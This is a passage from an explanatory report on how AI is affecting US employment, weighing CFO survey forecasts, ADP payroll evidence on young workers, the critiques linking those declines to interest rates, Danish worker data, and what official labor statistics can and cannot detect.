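The interval narrowed because the researchers combined the sectors differently, not because they collected more data. The margins of error for the four sectors are about 67,000, 148,000, 172,000 and 37,000 jobs. Adding them gives 424,000, which matches the March interval. This is too pessimistic, because it assumes that if chance made one sector's estimate too high, it made all four too high. The May interval matches the usual formula for independent errors:

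√(67² + 148² + 172² + 37²) ≈ 240 (thousand)

The revised interval is better because each sector's estimate comes from different companies. But it accounts only for chance variation in which companies ended up in the sample. It doesn't account for the width of the answer bands, executives who misunderstood the question, or possible differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

The figure also depends heavily on the 160 or so large companies. If they carry half the total weight, each carries about 0.3 percent on average. If one company of that weight changed its answer from "little to no change" to a cut of 1 to 5 percent, the expected national loss would rise by almost 13,000 jobs.

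The researchers also capped the size of the largest companies when weighting the answers, so that a few companies could not dominate the result. The cap makes the estimate of job losses more stable, but the estimate may be too low as a result, because the largest companies tend to expect the deepest cuts.

### Why large companies expect cuts

Large and small companies both reported that AI had almost no effect on their employment in 2025. Expectations for 2026 differed by company size, but only among companies that invest in AI. In that group, a company with ten times as many employees as another expected, on average, a change in employment about 0.67 percentage points lower.

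Baslandze and colleagues suggest that large companies are more likely to have many people doing a narrow range of tasks. The time AI saves these workers can add up to whole jobs, as at the company with ten receptionists described earlier. Large companies also have larger wage bills, so they gain more from reducing them. On a scale from 0 to 4, large companies rated cutting labor costs at 2.30 as a reason for investing in AI, compared with 1.86 for small ones.

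Companies' expectations about employment seem to depend on why they invest in AI. Among companies that invest, those that called lower labor costs a very or extremely important reason expected a change in employment about 1 percentage point lower than the others did. The researchers adjusted this difference for sector and other motives. Companies that wanted AI to improve their products expected higher revenue and no significant change in employment.

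Large and small companies expected almost the same increase in revenue from AI, about 1.8 percent, so the prospect of more customers doesn't by itself explain why small companies expect to hire. Both groups also expected almost the same increase in output per worker, about 3 percent.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If output per worker rises by 3 percent and revenue by only 1.8 percent, a company should need about 1.2 percent fewer workers, unless its prices or the quality of its products change. But large companies expected to cut only 0.70 percent of their workers, and small companies expected to add workers. If the executives were right about both productivity and revenue, the national job loss could be about three times the published figure.

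Baslandze and colleagues think a delay is the likely explanation. A company may spend the first half of the year learning to use AI and not sell the additional output until the following year. Executives may also count better quality as higher productivity before it brings in any money. Or executives may overestimate how much AI raises productivity, in which case the smaller job losses would make sense.

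### Why 44 percent of companies can replace roles with little effect on jobs

The survey also asked executives to describe, in their own words, the roles and responsibilities of employees that AI had replaced or would replace. Forty-four percent named some, 50 percent said there were none, and 6 percent were unsure.

The question covered responsibilities as well as whole roles and gave no time limit, so the result doesn't show that nearly half of US companies will replace workers with AI. A CFO who expected AI to take over data entry in 2029 could mention it here and still expect no change in total employment in 2026.

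Companies that named such roles expected AI to lower their employment by an average of 0.55 percent in 2026. Companies that named none expected an increase of 0.22 percent. If the unsure companies resemble those that named none, the average is:

(0.44 × −0.55) + (0.56 × 0.22) ≈ −0.12 percent

This is close to the decline of about 0.1 percent across the sample. At a company of the median size, 118 employees, a decline of 0.55 percent is about two-thirds of one job.

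Total employment can also stay about the same while the kinds of jobs change. On average, executives expected the share of their workforce in routine clerical jobs to fall by 0.76 percentage points in 2026, and the share in skilled technical jobs to rise by 0.62 points. In a company that keeps 1,000 employees, that would mean about eight fewer clerks and six more engineers or analysts. They expected the clerical share to be down 2.19 points and the technical share up 1.35 points by 2028.

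The executives' descriptions point the same way. They mentioned AI replacing office and administrative support work about twice as often as they mentioned AI improving it. For architects and engineers, they mentioned improvement ten times as often as replacement. (Graduate research assistants sorted the answers into occupations by hand. John Graham, the Duke professor who directs the survey, told the Richmond Fed's *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026) that the team had first tried using AI, which "didn't work very well".)

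### A larger survey in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) asked similar questions of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, at about the same time as the CFO Survey.

In the paper's first version, Yotzov and colleagues reported that over 80 percent of firms had seen no impact on either employment or productivity in the past three years (nine in ten in the revised abstract). But the executives they surveyed expected AI to lower employment by an average of 0.7 percent over the next three years, while raising productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent. These figures are much more consistent with each other than the CFOs' answers are, because output growing 0.6 points less than productivity implies a job loss of about that size.

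A minority of firms account for the expected decline. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 60 percent of firms expected no effect over the next three years. About 15 percent expected a cut of less than 5 percent, and about 5 percent expected a larger one. If the smaller cuts averaged 2.5 percent and the larger ones 10 percent, the 5 percent of firms with larger cuts would account for more than half of the expected losses.

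According to *Firm data on AI*, a summary by the finance research library Altiorem, the 0.7 percent decline would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs at existing firms by 2028. That is 0.7 percent of 250 million jobs, so the figure must cover all four countries. A 0.7 percent decline in the 135.6 million US jobs in the CFO study would be about 950,000 jobs over three years, or 316,000 a year. This is lower than 502,000 but within the CFO study's margin of error. The comparison is rough because US executives may have expected a larger or smaller decline than the four-country average.

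The agreement between the studies is encouraging, though they aren't fully independent. Brent Meyer of the Atlanta Fed worked on both, and the executives answered in the same few months, so they had probably read much of the same news about AI.

Altiorem adds that about two-thirds of the expected decline would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving. If that is right, layoff announcements and WARN notices would miss most of the decline even if every employer reported honestly.

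Yotzov and colleagues also found that employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, 1.2 percentage points above the executives' forecast of a 0.7 percent fall. Executives know more about hiring plans, so their forecast probably deserves more weight. But they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and some employees may have a better idea of which work it can't do. The employees' answers also came from separate surveys, so the two groups may not have worked for the same companies.

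### What executives know and don't know

The strongest argument for asking CFOs is that they approve budgets. Sonya Waddell, a Richmond Fed economist who worked on the study, said on the bank's podcast that a CFO isn't "all knowing" about technology but knows better than almost anyone how their own company will use it.

It also helps that the researchers publish combined results and data without company names. A CFO can't raise the share price by exaggerating what AI will do, as some companies may try to with public layoff announcements, and has no reason to hide planned cuts from employees or customers. But CFOs can still be too optimistic in private, especially if they have just approved a large AI budget.

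A harder problem is that executives had to compare the employment they expected with what it would have been without AI, a figure no budget contains. In early 2026, CFOs expected full-time employment at their companies to grow by an average of 2.2 percent during the year, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026). If AI was lowering employment by 0.37 percent, employment would have grown by about 2.6 percent without it. A company could therefore expand its workforce and still contribute to the 502,000. Some executives may have made this comparison, while others may have reported only whether they planned to grow or shrink.

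The question also covers only the company's own use of AI. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle claims faster, wins customers from a rival and hires 20 people, while the rival cuts 40 jobs. The insurer's CFO would report a gain from AI, but the rival's would probably blame lost sales. The survey would then record 20 new jobs, although the two companies together had lost 20. The survey can also overstate losses. If a company cuts jobs because of AI and dissatisfied customers move to a competitor, the competitor may hire people without connecting this to AI. The survey covers only existing companies, so it leaves out start-ups that AI makes possible.

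Baslandze and colleagues show that CFOs' past forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and costs were close to what happened. That is good evidence that CFOs take the survey seriously, but the test did not include employment, and there is some reason to doubt their employment forecasts. By the second quarter of 2026, their average forecast for full-time employment growth that year had risen to 3.6 percent. Across the private sector, that rate would add nearly 5 million jobs, which is hard to reconcile with a year in which US hiring had stalled by November.

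### Checking the forecast against 2026

For most respondents, the 12-month period ended in November or December 2026. The CFO Survey has not yet published a figure from a later wave for how many jobs AI removed in that period.

In early 2026, CFOs gave another forecast in response to a set of extra questions. About half expected no job losses from AI at their companies in either 2026 or 2028. Those who expected losses in 2026 expected slightly larger ones in 2028. Baslandze and colleagues did not combine these answers with their main results because the sample and the wording differed.

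Other results from 2026 show whether companies were hiring or laying off workers, but not how much of this was due to AI. Fuqua School of Business' *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026) reports that in February and March most firms were still hiring, though more to replace people than to fill new positions. By May and June, the number of firms laying off workers had jumped. The Richmond Fed reported that 57.1 percent of firms that were laying people off or leaving positions open gave uncertain demand as a reason. That doesn't rule out AI, since a company unsure of its sales may be more willing to use software for the work of someone who quits.

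The Cleveland Fed has begun asking firms about AI directly. Isler (2026), in *SORCE Insights*, describes a survey of firms in the bank's region, which includes Ohio and parts of neighboring states, from October 29 to November 5, 2026. The survey repeated questions on employment and hiring from the previous fall and added one that asked firms to describe AI's impact on both. Because the AI question was new, there are no 2025 answers to compare with the 2026 ones.

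The CFO Survey is better placed to test the forecast. Its 2025 questionnaire also asked how AI had affected total employment over the past 12 months, using the same bands. If the researchers asked the same companies that question again at the end of 2026, they could compare each company's answer with its forecast. They could also check the answers against headcounts at those companies and at competitors that didn't use AI, since the answers alone would only show whether CFOs still believed what they had said a year earlier.

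## Payroll records and the fall in jobs for young workers

Payroll records measure employment itself rather than executives' expectations of how AI will affect it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In June 2026, young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

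The 19 percent figure is a comparison between two groups of workers, not the share of young people's jobs that AI has removed. In the same records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent, and employment at all ages rose by about 6 percent.

### What the records cover

ADP runs the payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University studied the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70. Following the same firms prevents a new ADP client's existing staff from being counted as new hiring. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, though the results were similar when the researchers included them.

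The researchers divided workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over. They also divided occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings from 2023 with δ at 0.5. About 30 percent of the records had no job title, so they filled in what they could from the same person's records in other months.

The sample is large enough to follow small groups, such as young software developers, from month to month. But it doesn't represent the whole country, because it has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. It also has a larger share of workers in occupations exposed to AI than the US workforce does.

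### Where the 19 percent comes from

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 jobs at the start, there were 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other:

89 / 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other group. In July 2025, this gap was 15 percent.

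Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

The gap among young workers comes from hiring, so counts of layoffs would miss most of it. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at data on how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is responsible, because a general slump in office work would not obviously follow that pattern. But it is still a correlation, and the tasks people hand over to Claude may be routine ones that employers were already automating or sending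 abroad.

### Comparing workers at the same firm

Young people in exposed jobs tend to work for different firms from other young people. If software companies stop hiring while restaurants expand, exposed jobs will fall behind even if AI has no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also ran a regression that compares workers at the same firm in the same month. For each age group, it models the number of employees in firm *f*, exposure group *q* and month *t*:

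log(expected employees) = a(f, q) + b(f, t) + g(q, t)

The term *a* accounts for a firm's usual number of workers in each exposure group. The term *b* accounts for anything that changes employment by the same proportion across the firm in a given month, such as a drop in sales. The term *g* is the remaining change in an exposure group's employment since November 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth.

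For example, a firm starts with 50 young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 50 in the least exposed fifth. Its sales fall, and it is left with 36 in the most exposed group and 40 in the least exposed. The term *b* accounts for the 20 percent decline that both groups shared. The most exposed group fell by a further 10 percent (36 / 40 = 0.9), and *g* measures this difference.

This regression produced the study's earlier headline estimates. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 13 percent, which they updated to 16 percent that November. The newest results are weaker for the most exposed fifth. The table converts the published estimates into percentages. The original study's strict rules keep only firms with enough young workers, while the loose rules keep many smaller firms.

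| Version and rules for including firms | Decline in the most exposed fifth | Decline in the second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, strict rules | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| August 2026, strict rules | 5.2% (not significant) | 12.0% |
| August 2026, loose rules | 6.6% | 10.7% |

(The 11.0 percent in the first row comes from the figure that the latest version gives for the August 2025 estimate. It is somewhat lower than the 13 percent in the original headline.)

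Between the two versions, the researchers improved how they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and began filling in missing occupations. They say the within-firm estimates are the most sensitive to these changes. The better data halved the estimate for the occupations where AI should matter most, which is not reassuring, although the estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up.

The latest version emphasizes the 19 percent instead, because it "requires no modeling choices". That figure still depends on the choice to compare the top two fifths with the bottom three, and it does not adjust for differences between firms. The simple gap rose from 15 to 19 percent, while the within-firm decline for the most exposed fifth shrank, so the headline figures of 13, 16 and 19 percent do not show a steady rise in one measure.

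The within-firm figure could also be too low. If AI leads a firm to hire fewer young people in every kind of job, the loss is counted in *b* and left out of the figure. The regression also leaves out firms that have no young workers in some exposure groups, such as a small consultancy where everyone does office work.

### Why a 13 percent gap is not a number of jobs

Many different job totals are consistent with the same relative effect, which is the gap between two groups. The table starts with an invented economy that has 100,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 100,000 in other jobs. In every row, the exposed group ends up 13 percentage points behind the other group.

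| What happens | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs fall by 13% | 87,000 | 100,000 | −13,000 |
| Other jobs grow by 13% | 100,000 | 113,000 | +13,000 |
| Exposed jobs fall by 6% and others grow by 7% | 94,000 | 107,000 | +1,000 |
| 6,500 workers move from exposed jobs to other jobs | 93,500 | 106,500 | 0 |
| Exposed jobs fall by 20% and others by 7% | 80,000 | 93,000 | −27,000 |

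A worker who moves between the groups counts twice in the gap, because the move makes one group smaller and the other larger. In the fourth row, the gap is 13 points even though only 6.5 percent of exposed workers moved and nobody is out of work.

The ADP results are closest to the third row. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths and 43 in the other three. By June 2026, exposed jobs had fallen by six to about 51 and other jobs had risen by four to about 47, so the total had fallen by two. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been about 63 of them, 12 more than there were.

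So the same records could support a loss of two, six or 12 jobs per 100 young workers. The loss is 12 only if exposed jobs would have grown by 10 percent without AI and AI did not affect other jobs. But some of the growth in other jobs may have come from people who could not find exposed ones. If exposed employment would have stayed level without AI, and all four additional workers in other jobs would have had exposed jobs, then AI removed six exposed jobs and left two fewer young people employed.

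Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether employees were switching between exposure groups more often and found no meaningful change. This check would miss a graduate who wanted to be a market analyst but became a hotel receptionist, because payroll records show only the job the graduate got.

A large loss of jobs among young workers can also be a small share of total employment. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) estimate that a decline of about 8 percent among workers under 30 corresponds to about 2 percent of total employment, because that group makes up a quarter of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19 percent loss across the whole age group would lower total employment by less than 2 percent.

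The ADP percentages may not apply to the whole country either. In the ADP sample, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 13.2 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In a large Census Bureau survey, they fell only 2.2 points behind over the same period, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the decline started too early for AI to be the main cause. Job postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and the most exposed occupations are common in finance, information and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto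 Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

They also doubt that companies could have replaced workers so quickly. Almost half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for large companies. Early chatbots were unreliable, and a company would have needed time to build them into its systems and reorganize its staff.

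They explain why a general hiring slowdown can look like a problem only for the young. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, employers hire nobody and lay nobody off. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25 percent because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no 22-year-olds join. The group aged 26 to 30 stays the same size because the people who turn 26 replace those who turn 31.

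A hiring freeze at every level of seniority can therefore reduce employment in the youngest group alone. This makes the fact that older workers are doing well weaker evidence that AI is replacing beginners. Consistent with this, Iscenko and Curto Millet find that postings for junior and senior positions fell roughly in parallel in the occupations most exposed to AI.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance records. It estimates the risk that workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming benefits, by state and month, from January 2015 to October 2025. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release.

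Frank and colleagues then found a large effect on exposed occupations when their model allowed only for a change after ChatGPT's release. When they also let interest rates affect exposed occupations differently from others, the ChatGPT effect was no longer statistically significant and added almost nothing to the model's accuracy. A study could therefore easily mistake the effect of interest rates for the effect of AI. The comparison cannot fully separate the two, because rates rose over much of the period when chatbots were spreading.

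Benefit claims also miss people who never got a first job, the group that the ADP study suggests is losing out. To cover them, Frank and colleagues examined the careers of more than 10 million people on LinkedIn. Graduates from 2021 and 2022 were less successful than earlier classes at getting the jobs most exposed to AI, and their difficulties began before ChatGPT was released. They also had more trouble getting well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the market for graduates was weak for reasons beyond AI.

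Besides interest rates, the fall in jobs has other possible causes unrelated to AI. Technology companies may have been correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic. A US tax change in 2022 may also have discouraged hiring, because it made companies spread the deduction for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once. Frank and colleagues do not claim to know which of these causes mattered most.

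### The replies and checks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from firms that ADP has followed since 2018. They compared employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, adjusting for other characteristics of the occupations. They agree that their results are not causal estimates, but they doubt that interest rates explain the gap in growth between the two groups.

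| Adjustment | How far the most exposed fifth fell behind |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Opportunities to work from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (not significant) |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the result. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods industries such as construction. It may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies and banks, so this check is weaker evidence than it seems.

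Adjusting for education matters much more. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that hurts people with degrees. The adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, but it removes an error if employers want fewer graduates for some other reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range. They also find a gap between more and less exposed occupations when they look only at those with few graduates, so a weak job market for graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

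The same result helps answer the argument about aging. People often start exposed professional jobs at 22 or later, after college, while many people in less exposed jobs start younger and age into the group. A hiring freeze could therefore reduce the number of young workers more in exposed jobs than in others. This difference in starting age is smaller among jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, yet the researchers still find a similar employment gap.

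They also reran the analysis without computer occupations, which barely changed the result, and without technology firms, which reduced the gap from 19.3 to 16.6 points in the sample that starts in 2021. Five other exposure measures gave similar patterns. The decline was steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, but the fall continued through mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. This is their best answer to critics who blame interest rates or over-hiring, since the effect of a one-time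 shock should fade.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they conceded that the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024 once they control for changes at each firm. They think other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. A start in 2024 fits better with the time companies need to adopt AI, but it also means that the 19 percent figure, measured from November 2022, probably includes some losses that AI did not cause.

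### Denmark: no effect on hours or earnings

Exposure studies have to guess where employers use AI, but *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, uses surveys of workers. The surveys, conducted in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official employment records to compare how earnings and hours changed among workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not.

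In a 2026 version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard report effects close to zero on both earnings and recorded hours. Their confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The effects were this small even though most Danish employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive.

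The result is strong evidence that chatbots had not cut the pay or hours of the people using them, but weaker evidence about jobs that employers never filled. Comparing accountants who use AI with accountants who don't leaves out graduates whom no accounting firm hired, so it cannot show the loss of those jobs.

Comparing workplaces is more informative, because a workplace that stops hiring beginners should record fewer hours. But the loss could be too small to detect. If nine of a workplace's 100 employees are aged 22 to 25, a 19 percent decline in that group cuts total employment by about 1.7 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard cannot rule out losses of up to 2 percent. They would also miss any decline that affected workplaces with and without chatbots equally, for example if employers without chatbots put off hiring because they expected to adopt them soon.

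Humlum and Vestergaard report that their null results also hold for early-career jobs, which answers part of this objection. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that the Danish records show a decline in early-career employment, but the comparison between workplaces does not point to AI as the cause. The Danish results also cover only the two years after ChatGPT's release, ending in late 2024, and the within-firm decline in the ADP records became noticeable that year. Denmark and the United States could therefore differ less than the headlines suggest.

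### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger of Harvard University, also compared adopters with other firms but reached a different result. They used résumés and job postings to track junior and senior employment at each firm. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised a job dedicated to bringing generative AI into its work. About 10,600 firms, or 3.7 percent of the sample, had done so.

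From 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms. The firms hired fewer people into entry-level positions, which matches the pattern in the ADP records. Because this study separates junior from senior workers, it can detect a loss too small to see in a firm's total hours.

The measure of adoption is narrow, though. A firm that buys ChatGPT subscriptions for everyone but never advertises for an AI specialist counts as a non-adopter. Firms that do advertise for one may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway, perhaps because they had over-hired or were moving toward more specialized work. Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment in the study's overall figures had already started to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022.

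The result is also a relative effect. If a bank that adopts AI turns away ten graduates and banks that haven't adopted it hire all ten, junior employment falls at the first bank and rises at the others, but the total stays the same.

### Newer evidence from 2026

Lee Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, examined early-career hiring in government employment records, which cover far more employers than ADP's. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, Tucker found that hiring in industries exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have started earlier. The records list each worker's industry but not their occupation, so a bank's programmers and security guards count as equally exposed.

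*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. This is hard to reconcile with a large net loss of jobs for graduates, but it is consistent with the ADP results, because graduates who take jobs less exposed to AI are not unemployed.

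Better evidence would come from linking each firm's actual use of AI to its payroll, including the ages and occupations of the people it hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot do this with their current data, because ADP removes the information that identifies each firm.

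## What official labor statistics can and cannot detect

No federal agency publishes a count of the jobs that AI has eliminated. The government does measure employment, unemployment, hiring and layoffs every month, and its surveys represent the whole country, unlike ADP's records. Researchers who have searched these figures have found no clear effect of AI on the labor market as a whole. This finding is less reassuring if only large losses would show up in the figures.

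### What the surveys record

Four surveys from the Bureau of Labor Statistics bear most directly on job losses.

| Survey | Who answers | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll survey | 119,000 businesses and government agencies, monthly | Number of jobs in each industry | Occupations, reasons for changes |
| Household survey | 60,000 households, monthly | Who is working, in what occupation, and who is looking for work | Why an employer ended a job |
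| Job openings and labor turnover survey | About 20,000 workplaces, monthly | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs | Occupations, reasons for layoffs |
| Displaced worker supplement | Members of the surveyed households, every two years | Job losses over the previous three years | Technology as a reason |

None of the four official sources records AI as a cause of job loss. The household survey separates people who lost a job from those who quit or are looking for their first one. In October 2026, 3.2 million of the 7.1 million unemployed had lost a job or finished a temporary one, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no figure for how many of them lost work because of automation.

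The displaced worker supplement comes closest to recording why people lost their jobs. It counts people who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, did not have enough work, or abolished their position or shift. A claims clerk whose work went to an AI system would probably choose the third reason, as would a clerk who lost a job after the company merged with a rival.

Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. The next survey is due in January 2028, so a worker who loses a job to AI today will not appear in this survey until then.

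The payroll and turnover surveys classify jobs by industry, not occupation. The bureau publishes annual employment estimates for each occupation, but each combines three years of data. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) notes that these estimates can therefore show changes only over three-year periods.

### New questions about AI

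The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In 2025 it added questions about AI, including one on whether AI is increasing or decreasing a business's total employment. SIEPR reports that only 5 percent of firms see any effect, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

Even if as many firms are hiring as cutting, the number of jobs added may differ from the number lost, since large companies may be cutting while small ones hire, as in the CFO Survey. The Census survey also has a lower response rate than the bureau's surveys.

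The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not plan to add AI questions to its American Time Use Survey until January 2027, and those questions cover who uses AI and for which tasks, not whether anyone lost a job. The bureau still needed clearance from the White House budget office when FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) described the plan. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that the Labor Department has also sought data from technology companies to supplement its own statistics.

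In the 2026 spending law, Congress encouraged the bureau to evaluate AI's effect on job loss and creation, FedScoop reported. A group of senators then asked for AI questions in the household survey and data on occupations in the turnover survey, in a letter published by Senator Young's office.

Data on occupations would probably help more than asking employers why they cut jobs. In the early 2000s, the bureau asked employers the reasons for their mass layoffs. From 2004 through 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work abroad. Economists who later compared industries estimated that growing imports from China had eliminated about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period, almost seven times as many.

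The two figures measure different things, since a factory can lose customers to Chinese competitors without moving any work abroad. But asking employers why they cut jobs can miss the underlying cause. The factory's manager would have reported weak sales, much as a call center that loses a client to a chatbot would report a lost contract.

### How much has the mix of occupations changed?

Without a survey question that asks directly about jobs lost to AI, researchers have to look for signs of its effects in other statistics. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tested whether the mix of occupations has changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI were eliminating office jobs on a large scale, clerks and programmers should make up a shrinking share of workers.

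The standard measure of such a change is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

The sum runs over all occupations. Suppose an economy starts with 20 percent clerks, 10 percent programmers, 30 percent nurses and 40 percent drivers. Three years later, clerks are down to 17 percent, nurses are up to 33 percent and the other shares are the same. The absolute changes add up to 6 points, and half of that is 3, so 3 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The formula halves the sum because each shift appears in it twice, as a loss in one occupation and a gain in another.

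The mix of jobs is always changing, so a measure of that change means little without a comparison. The Yale researchers therefore compared the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they report that the mix changed slightly faster this time, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed about the same.

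A 2026 Brookings review of the research gives a similar result for about three years. It finds that the mix of jobs has changed at a similar pace to the years after the computer and internet eras began, which it dates to 1984 and 1996, and that the change has not sped up since ChatGPT's release. The mix changed more between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but that period includes the pandemic.

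The Yale researchers point out that computers and the internet took decades to transform work, so a match with the early years of those technologies is not evidence that AI will have little effect.

The test also isn't very sensitive. Suppose AI removed 502,000 jobs in a year, as the finance chiefs expected, and everyone who lost one moved to an occupation that AI doesn't affect. About 0.3 percent of workers would have changed occupations, which would raise the index by at most 0.3 points. A loss of 1.5 million jobs would raise it by about 0.9 points.

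Some job losses would not raise the Yale measure at all. If AI reduced employment by 2 percent in every occupation, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same. The shares would also stay the same if software companies replaced young programmers with older ones, so the Yale result doesn't contradict the decline in young workers' employment in the ADP records. The researchers compare their method to a fire alarm that might miss a small stove fire but would clearly detect a house burning down.

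### Unemployment among exposed workers

Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, looked for people who had lost jobs exposed to AI and not found others. Using the household survey, they found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. According to Brookings, the result was broadly the same across several measures of exposure.

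SIEPR's brief, co-written by Erika McEntarfer, who headed the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, extends this test into 2026. It finds that unemployment has risen about as much among the most exposed fifth of workers as among the least exposed, and concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small for now.

This comparison could miss many lost jobs because most people who lose a job do not stay unemployed. Among the long-tenured workers in the latest displaced worker supplement, 66.1 percent had another job by January 2026, 15.7 percent had left the labor force and only 18.3 percent were unemployed. The most exposed fifth contains about 34 million people. If 502,000 of them lost their jobs and 18.3 percent of those were unemployed, that would be about 92,000 people, and the group's unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.3 points. The rate would rise by about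 1.5 points, which would be hard to overlook, only if all 502,000 stayed unemployed.

An increase of that size could easily be noise. The margin of error for a monthly change in the national unemployment rate is about 0.3 percentage points. With a fifth of the sample, it would be roughly √5 times as large, or 0.7 points. SIEPR's quarterly figures are more precise than monthly ones, but probably not precise enough to detect a difference of two or three tenths of a point.

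The comparison also leaves out people looking for their first job, because researchers sort the unemployed by their last occupation. There were 778,000 such people in October 2026. If AI mainly prevents graduates from being hired, many of the people it harms will not be counted in either fifth.

### How large a loss would be visible?

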